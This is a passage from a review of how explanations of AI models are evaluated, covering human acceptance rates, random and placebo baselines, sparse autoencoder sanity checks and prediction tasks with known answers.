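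When judges disagree this much, a unanimous pass rate depends on the size of the panel. Adding two more judges of the same explanations could only lower the rate. Requiring unanimity makes sense if a system will show one explanation to many readers, which is the situation Wiegreffe and colleagues had in mind. The share of individual approvals is more informative for a developer who wants to know how often a single reader will be satisfied.

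### Five attempts at each explanation

GPT-3's first explanation for each problem used the most probable word at every step. The other four included some randomness and were worse on average. All three judges accepted only 25.1% of these four for the commonsense questions and 11.3% for the inference problems. But with five attempts, the share of commonsense questions with at least one explanation that all three judges accepted rose from 46.3% to 79.5%, and the share of inference problems rose from 31.5% to 51.2%.

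Some of this increase may be due to luck in the judging. If three judges each decided by tossing a coin, a single explanation would get all three approvals 12.5% of the time, but at least one in a set of five would do so 49% of the time, even though none was better than the others.

A reader also needs to be shown the acceptable explanation rather than one of the other four. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a second model on the judges' verdicts to choose one explanation from each set. The judges unanimously approved its choice for 59.9% of the commonsense questions, compared with 30.6% for a random choice and 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. A version that was not given the question still reached 47.3%. The judges' verdicts must therefore depend partly on features of the text, such as fluency, that are unrelated to whether it answers the question.

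### More recent acceptance rates

GPT-3's scores are now weak evidence of what current models can do. Anyone repeating the study with a newer model would need to have the old explanations judged again too, because judges' standards may have risen since 2021.

The closest recent figures come from an AI judge in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026). Ghari, Peters and colleagues trained a small language model to explain ratings of how accurate summaries were, how successful attempts to get harmful instructions from an AI assistant were, and how much a reader would like a book. A different model then accepted or rejected each explanation. To pass, an explanation had to identify relevant evidence, connect it to the task, contain enough substance for a reader to understand the rating, and be specific.

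The judge accepted 98.2% of the explanations about summaries, 84.6% of those about harmful instructions and 99.9% of those about books. When the researchers replaced parts of the explanations with generic text, the acceptance rates fell to 68.0%, 33.8% and 84.6%. The judge evidently noticed the difference, but it still accepted most of the damaged explanations about summaries and books. Accepting them was not always a mistake, because they kept some useful parts. Still, the 99.9% acceptance rate for books is weaker evidence that those explanations were good, because the judge also accepted 84.6% of the damaged ones.

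These rates cannot be compared with GPT-3's because the tasks, the judge and the criteria all differ. It is also unknown whether people would accept as many of the same explanations.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often absolute and relative judgements conflict, using chatbot answers instead of explanations. People rated single answers from 1 to 7. People also compared the same answers in pairs and said which was better or that they were equal. The researchers counted a higher rating as a preference and checked whether the direct comparison agreed.

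The two methods gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons. In about 45% of all comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner, and in 14.2% they produced opposite winners. When both methods produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

Much of this conflict could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and rankings, scored the same way, is about 63%, so changing the type of question may have added little disagreement.

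Another of their experiments suggests that the type of question does matter. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 553 questions, and two scoring models, one trained on ratings and the other on rankings, each picked the best answer. When human judges compared the chosen answers with those of a reference chatbot, the model trained on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When judges rated the answers instead, the model trained on rankings gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings 5.0. Training on rankings looked about twice as effective when judges compared answers and no better when they rated them, although with 553 questions some of the difference could be chance.

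### Rating scales without a passing mark

A rating on a five-point scale applies to a single explanation, but it shows whether that explanation is acceptable only if the scale has a passing mark. The largest collection of such ratings is PASTA, which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. It covers 20 methods that explain how models classify images. Fourteen highlight parts of the image, and six list concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Twenty-four trained people in India rated 21,100 explanations. For each explanation, five of them answered six questions, which produced 633,000 ratings in total.

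Two of the questions were about how much an explanation changed after slight or strong alterations to the image. The average scores for the other four, out of 5, were:

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the prediction? | 2.83 |
| Can it be trusted? | 2.82 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 3.46 |
| Could people of different backgrounds understand it? | 3.44 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues did not define a passing mark, so scores above or below the midpoint of 3 do not show that the methods are clear but untrustworthy. Their scale runs from one star, for total disagreement with the rater's own reasoning, to five stars, for total agreement. Average scores also do not show how many explanations would pass. If the passing mark were 4, a method that always scored 3 would never pass, while one that scored 5 half the time and 1 the other half would pass half the time,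 though both average 3.

Kazmierczak and colleagues take the lower scores on the first two questions as a sign that current methods convey poorly how models behave. Their other results cast doubt on this, because the correlations between the ratings on all four questions and four measures of faithfulness were all between −0.05 and 0.11. A low score may instead mean that the model does not reason as the rater would, which a faithful explanation ought to reveal.

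A rating scale can include a passing mark. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a seven-point scale on which 3 to 5 means "OK, but not good enough" and 5 to 7 means good to very good. For one criterion, the middle band is for explanations that give a reason for the prediction but not the main one. A score of 6 is clearly a pass and a 4 is clearly a fail, but a 5 falls into both bands.

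Even a rating scale with a zero may measure only how explanations compare with each other. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people rated written explanations against highlighted words, and 0 meant "about the same". The written explanations averaged 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for understandability, so people clearly preferred them to the highlighting, but they could have found both inadequate.

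### Accepting explanations that do not fit the model

The main objection to acceptance rates is that people accept plausible explanations even when the explanations misdescribe the model. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a study of simulated rescue robots. Some robots cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. A language model explained the robots' moves using either decision rules that approximated their behaviour or examples of what they had done.

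The same move can fit both strategies, because a robot going east might be on its way to clear rubble or to explore a room. The researchers checked 20 explanations of each type for ambiguous moves by robots that were exploring. Of the explanations based on rules, 90% identified the strategy. None of those based on examples did, because the language model attributed the moves to clearing rubble.

Twenty-nine participants then predicted the robots' next moves. Their odds of being right were about 14 times as high with the rule-based explanations as with the example-based ones, yet they showed no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some admitted that an example-based explanation did not match the robot's strategy but said they liked it as much or more. Their reason was that it could have been true of a robot with a different strategy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people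 tend to be "overly generous in accepting explanations".

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Participants had compared explanations in pairs rather than accepting or rejecting each one, and the paper does not report how many gave this reason. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people cannot reliably spot false statements in explanations, because participants were not significantly more likely to flag an explanation that contained one. But the estimate is so imprecise that the odds of flagging an explanation with a false statement could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to ten times the odds of flagging one without.

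Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer the problems itself, and it got 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the inference problems right. Judges accepted its explanations about equally often whether it had answered correctly or not. When it had answered incorrectly, its explanation argued for an answer it had not chosen, so the explanation could not have been the reason for its choice. The researchers advised against using such explanations in practice until this was better understood.

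*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations of recommendations. Human raters favoured a type of explanation whose claims about the user's tastes and how the recommender worked could not be correct. They also tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation of 0.46.

One reply, from Zhang and colleagues, is that an explanation only needs to be "faithful enough to be *useful*", just as rough ideas about why a pet behaves as it does help its owner plan. This is reasonable, but it tests explanations by whether they are useful instead of whether people accept them. The example-based explanations fail that test, since participants who liked them predicted the robots' moves much less accurately.

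Another defence of acceptance rates is that people do not approve of everything. Judges rejected CoS-E's explanations, whose faults were visible in the text, about 95% of the time. But people are poor judges of whether an explanation fits a model, because they cannot see inside the model. This hardly matters to a teacher who wants a clear justification of an answer already known to be correct, and for whom students' acceptance is relevant evidence, but it matters a great deal to a bank that wants to know why its model refused a loan.

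Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using human ratings together with measures of faithfulness, since each captures something the other misses. They trained a network to predict people's ratings and used it to adjust RISE, a method that finds important regions by hiding random parts of an image. When they combined the predicted ratings with the model's own output, the heatmaps located objects slightly better. When they used the predicted ratings alone, the heatmaps began to mark regions that had not mattered to the model and to leave out others that had.

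## Tests against no explanation, random explanations and known answers

A high acceptance rate means little if almost any explanation would get one. For example, one AI judge accepted most explanations of book ratings even after researchers had damaged the explanations. To interpret a score, we need to compare it to the score for no explanation, a meaningless one, or one taken from a randomised model.

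A floor is an explanation that researchers know in advance contains nothing about the model. If a method beats it, the method's explanation must contain something that helps with the task. The floor is therefore a kind of anchor item, and it makes the comparison partly absolute. The comparison can show that a method is better than nothing, but not that it is good enough.

### What each floor rules out

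| Floor | What a higher score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Readers could have done as well from the input and output alone | Any explanation might have helped, perhaps by making readers look for longer |
| A placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing about the model | Readers only needed something to look at | The explanation may describe the input and not the model |
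| The same method applied to a randomised model | The method does equally well whatever the model has learned | The explanation may be incomplete, misleading or too hard to use |

Suppose the bank's loan officers predict 60% of the model's decisions correctly with no explanation, 62% with randomly placed highlights, 66% with highlights from a randomised model and 71% with the real ones. The real highlights add 11 percentage points. Two of those points come from having any highlights. Four come from things the method would highlight for any model, such as unusually large numbers. Only five depend on what the bank's model has learned. Researchers whose only control group saw no explanations would credit the method with all 11 points.

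A study with a placebo group still needs a group that gets no explanation, because a placebo can distract people and make them do worse. This may have happened in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues.

### Early checks on heatmaps

Randomising a model's weights became a well-known test in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers and drew the heatmaps again. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced heatmaps that looked much the same. Those heatmaps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the image whether or not the network has learned anything.

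In 2019, Hooker and colleagues compared explanation methods with a random ranking of pixels in a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They removed the pixels that each method ranked most important, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Retraining made sure that accuracy did not fall merely because the images were unfamiliar to the network. Several popular methods did no better than the random ranking.

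*Challenging Common Interpretability Assumptions in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) brought the idea to human studies by using placebo explanations as a control. Real attributions improved people's decisions only marginally, and in some cases made the decisions worse.

### When attributions cannot beat guessing

These experiments tested particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For some common questions about a model, these methods cannot guarantee better answers than random guessing.

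A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image:

sum of attributions = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score is the same as it would be if the model contained only that feature's function.

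Suppose a model scores loan applications by income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero, which gets a score of 0. If an applicant who earns 50,000 gets a score of 0.6, completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at 50,000 or peaked at 0.8 for an income of 40,000 and is now falling, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether earning more would help or hurt. If the model also adds separate scores for age and savings, linearity requires the attribution for income to stay the same, so the problem remains.

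Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's question as a statistical test. Let *h*(*a*) be the probability that a reader who sees attribution *a* answers that the output rises with income. The test's sensitivity is the lowest value of *h*(*a*) among all models whose output rises, and its specificity is the lowest value of 1 − *h*(*a*) among all models whose output falls. A perfect reader scores 1 on both, for a total of 2. A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores a half on both, for a total of 1. If a rising model and a falling model share the same attribution *a*, then

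sensitivity + specificity ≤ *h*(*a*) + (1 − *h*(*a*)) = 1

and no way of reading the attribution can beat the coin. Most of the proof consists of showing that such pairs always exist.

The proof needs conditions on the data and the models. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include some values outside the range the reader is asking about. One training example outside that range is enough. The possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with many different shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

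The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about the models that training tends to produce. Relying on that requires a further assumption about those models, however, and Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. In a medical example they give, researchers had concluded that a clinical trial's entry criteria did not affect its results because the criteria had SHAP values near zero. Values near zero do not generally imply this. Integrated Gradients came second of eight methods in the combined ranking by Duan and colleagues, so a method can rank high for faithfulness and still offer no guarantee on a question that matters to users. For the loan applicant, a simpler approach is to change the income and run the model again.

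### Autoencoder features against neurons

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the model's basic units.

In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what the texts have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. The better the predictions, the higher the score. In the study, features scored significantly higher than neurons on average.

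This result only compares features with neurons, which are a weak baseline. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, they found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. They also had stronger evidence about a few chosen features. When they raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This supports their description of that feature, but not their descriptions of the millions of others.

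In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a baseline, on copies of the same models with random weights. In many cases, features from the random copies scored about as high as features from the trained models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word as a control, the features scored near chance, so the metric does not give everything a high score.

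The random copies scored well because most of their features were active on one word or a few, which made them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The metric may still be right about interpretability, since a feature for a single word may be perfectly understandable.

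Random models do not always score so high. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer models. They also cite work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

### Partly random autoencoders

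Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates which features are active and how strongly. The decoder assigns each feature a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of internal activity, and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the model's original activity. The researchers built three baselines:

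- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The encoder learns freely.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that make each feature active are random. Only the thresholds for activity and the decoder learn.

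In the main comparison in the paper's abstract, the baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretability and fully trained autoencoders score 0.90. In this version of the test, a language model judges 100 texts per feature, half of which activate the feature, so guessing would score 0.50. The high-scoring baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, scores 0.88 in the detailed results, so it achieves about 95% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing.

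The table shows three other measures for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, and random guessing scores 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

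| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but they take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but each is much worse on the other measure. They also compared trained and frozen versions across two models, with three training runs each. The trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

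An edit that does nothing should still score about 0.5 on the editing measure, because the measure averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. One frozen autoencoder on the model Llama-3-8B reconstructed none of the model's activity and scored exactly at chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with about 0.53 for fully trained autoencoders. When frozen autoencoders match trained ones at editing on this model, it is probably because neither kind edits facts much better than doing nothing.

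### Are the features bad, or the metric?

If a random autoencoder really scores as high as a trained one, either training adds nothing or the metric cannot detect what it adds. The soft-frozen decoder cannot settle this because it isn't fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has the form

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (new direction)

where training can choose any new direction perpendicular to the start. If a true feature lies in that new direction, the result has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can thus point towards a true feature about 30 times as strongly as a random direction would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature,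 but this only rules out close alignment, not partial learning.

The automated interpretability score also depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both baselines with restricted decoders train their encoders freely, so they keep the part this metric tests. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for this metric, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The metric can therefore distinguish learned patterns of activity from random ones, at least on average.

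But it is weaker evidence about a single feature. The autoencoders on Gemma had 73,728 features each, so 30% would be about 22,000 features that scored above 0.7 despite having random patterns of activity. Some had convincing descriptions, because in such a large collection some random patterns will happen to match a concept.

The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 may also be noise. Chanin (2026) ran several metrics five times on the same autoencoder in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. For automated interpretability, two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable. The gap of 0.02 is barely larger, and it comes from single runs on 200 features per autoencoder.

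The baselines are therefore better evidence against the metrics than against the features. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, each with the right number of features and the right number active at once, and checked how many of the original directions appeared in the decoder.

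When all features were equally common, a type called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 to any learned direction, although it reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 1 in 16 data points and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. TopK then recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

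These results show how far each type falls short of a perfect score, which the frozen baselines cannot show. They also show why beating a random baseline is not enough. Random directions in 100 dimensions would almost never reach a similarity of 0.8 to a true feature, so an autoencoder that recovers 7–9% of the true features does far better than chance, but it still misses more than 90% of them.

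*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes another test on artificial data, in which a perfect match scores 1. The directions from a trained TopK autoencoder scored 0.87, compared with 0.30 for random directions. A slower method of learning directions reached 0.94 whether it started from random directions or the autoencoder's, but it needed about 50 rounds from the random directions and only 5 from the autoencoder's.

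The main objection to artificial data is that real features may behave differently. In the first test, each feature was active independently of the others, which is unlikely in language. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. They also suggest that TopK succeeded because the set-up was simple, since frozen versions of TopK did nearly as well as trained ones on real language models. But this suggestion relies on the same metrics that they consider unable to certify good features, so TopK might recover real features better without scoring better on those metrics.

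Known answers can also expose faults in a metric. Chanin used artificial data with 16,384 known features and built an "oracle" autoencoder from them, so a sound metric should rank it first. One metric measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association, such as one between being a doctor and being male, by switching off the relevant features. It ranked 11 of 35 trained autoencoders above the oracle. Another metric, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). Probing scores correlated much better, at 0.48 to 0.87, on tasks that involved features the autoencoders were expected to learn.

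Chanin could not test automated interpretability this way, because that method requires real text and the artificial features have no meaning in language. The metric that gave 0.87 and 0.90 has therefore still not been checked this way.

### The dead-salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and they had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

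*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test to catch similar errors in research on AI models. Researchers first apply an explanation method to the trained model and score the result. They then apply the same method to *B* randomised models and count how many score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

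If 3 of 99 random models match or beat the trained model, p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the trained model were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would rank in the top four only 4% of the time. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained model itself, so the p-value can never be zero. With three random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, and researchers need at least 19 random models to reach 0.05.

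The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than random guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about the words in a review, and words such as "excellent" may be enough for a probe to classify it. In identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

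The result depends on which parts of the model researchers randomise. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the layers of a small language model but kept its learned representations of individual words. These word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The outputs of the random layers explained about 38%, and those of the trained model's final layers explained significantly more, so the trained layers contribute something beyond the individual words. If the researchers had also randomised the word representations, they would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned anything about places.

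A high p-value doesn't prove that the trained model contains nothing special. In the film-review experiment, the later layers showed a growing advantage over the random copies, and a more sensitive test might have confirmed it.

### Why beating a floor is not enough

If a method cannot beat an empty explanation, the test gives no reason to use it. A method must therefore beat this baseline before anyone can claim that the explanation itself helps. The baseline also has to be truly empty, and the soft-frozen decoder was not. Even with an empty baseline, several kinds of bad explanation can pass the test.

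Some features are active only on texts that fit their label, but miss many such texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A poor match between the new texts and the originals does not explain these failures, because human judges found 79% of a sample that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" had this fault, an auditor who relied on it would miss at least half of such requests.

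An explanation can also beat every random model and still describe only part of what the trained model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher explains the output by A alone, and another by B alone. Both explanations predict the correct output for every input, so a researcher has to change a unit directly to find what they omit. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0.

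## Tasks that test understanding against chance

Giving readers a task with right answers is a more direct way to test whether an explanation helps them. People who guess between two answers are right half the time, which provides a baseline that preference questions lack. But people can sometimes beat 50% without understanding the explanation, so researchers have redesigned the tests several times to prevent this.

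### Predicting a model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

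In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Participants saw no explanations for the test inputs, because an explanation often reveals the output. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

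The test also had to keep participants from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. The review model was right about 81% of the time, so anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one could predict about 81% of its outputs without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs for the forward test so that the model was right on half of them, which means that someone who always gives the right answer scores only 50%.

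Before seeing any explanations, participants averaged 63% for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points each method added. The first two columns of numbers and the last two group the same answers differently.

| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
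| Prototype (a similar training example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME for incomes (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). If no explanation had any effect, about one would still be significant by chance. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

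Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME and the combined explanations received the highest ratings for both kinds of data, although the combined explanations did not clearly help. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The ratings may therefore have had little or no connection with how much the explanations helped.

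### Three tasks with images

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave each participant only one type of explanation, because people who take a test twice may improve through practice. Participants studied five images with a model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. While studying, some saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, some saw no explanation, and others saw a placebo, which was a map of whatever stands out in the image, made by a program that didn't use the model.

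The researchers recruited 1,150 people and used about 240 for each of three tasks. In one task, the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In another, it used leaves to distinguish two plant families. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds for some conditions.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
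|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency maps | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted the model equally well for dogs and for leaves. But the heatmaps added 21 points for dogs and only 7 for leaves, and the gain for leaves was not significant. The heatmaps added less there because people could already learn a lot from the leaves alone. Seeing this pattern requires both the final accuracy and the gain.

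Which method helped most also depended on the task. Saliency maps were among the least helpful methods for dogs but among the most helpful for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear could matter for its shape, size or colour. In support, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help.

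### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and four possible predictions, each with an explanation but no species name. They had to choose the correct prediction, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Each study had 50 participants.

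With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants chose the correct species 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When also asked which of the four species the model had predicted, they answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The heatmaps therefore seem to have helped people recognise the model's prediction without helping them judge whether it was correct.

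The results for BagNet, another method in the study, show that people can fail to identify a model's prediction even from a complete explanation. BagNet draws a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each one, and predicts the class with the highest total. A person who could always tell which heatmap had the highest total would always know the model's prediction. Participants identified the prediction only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked too similar.

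### Language models in place of people

Some researchers now give prediction tests to language models, which are cheaper than human participants. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can predict another model's outputs well without any explanation. They told it only the task and the class names. On several datasets it still predicted more than 70% of the other model's outputs, although that model was wrong on half of the inputs.

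Always giving the right answer would score 50% on these inputs. To reach 70%, the language model also had to match at least 40% of the tested model's mistakes (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%), which it may have done because the same texts were hard for both models. Adding explanations produced only small gains for three of the four language models tried, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern.

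Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" makes it harder to answer from general knowledge, but it also means an explanation can score well by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation method that gave only the real name of each class. It beat all the genuine methods of its type, although it contained nothing about how the model makes decisions. The language model could use the real names to classify the texts itself.

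### Recognising what activates a unit

Researchers can also test whether people understand a single part of a model. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a recognition task for individual units, such as one channel in a layer of an image network. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine from the opposite extreme. They had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the unit strongly.

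The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on nine models, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. When the reference images were natural photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, were less helpful.

None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a difference of at least 10 percentage points would matter in practice.

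The 80% accuracy is for the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs come from the far ends of the unit's activation range. The researchers also tested two of the models with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell steeply even when the strongly activating photograph still ranked above 99% of all photographs. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to 50% at that level. With natural ones, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

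A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit strongly, since only about 13,000 of the dataset's roughly 1.3 million photographs activate it more. Participants had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, without learning much about when else it is active. The units they understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

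*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline when the test questions were answered by a program that measured image similarity. The program often got a perfect score on the easiest questions, so those questions could not separate good units from very good ones.

### When uninformed people beat 50%

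Participants can also solve the recognition task by elimination. If one of the new photographs resembles the images that leave the unit inactive, they can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what activates it. Participants should then have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 answers from 46 people), both significantly above 50%.

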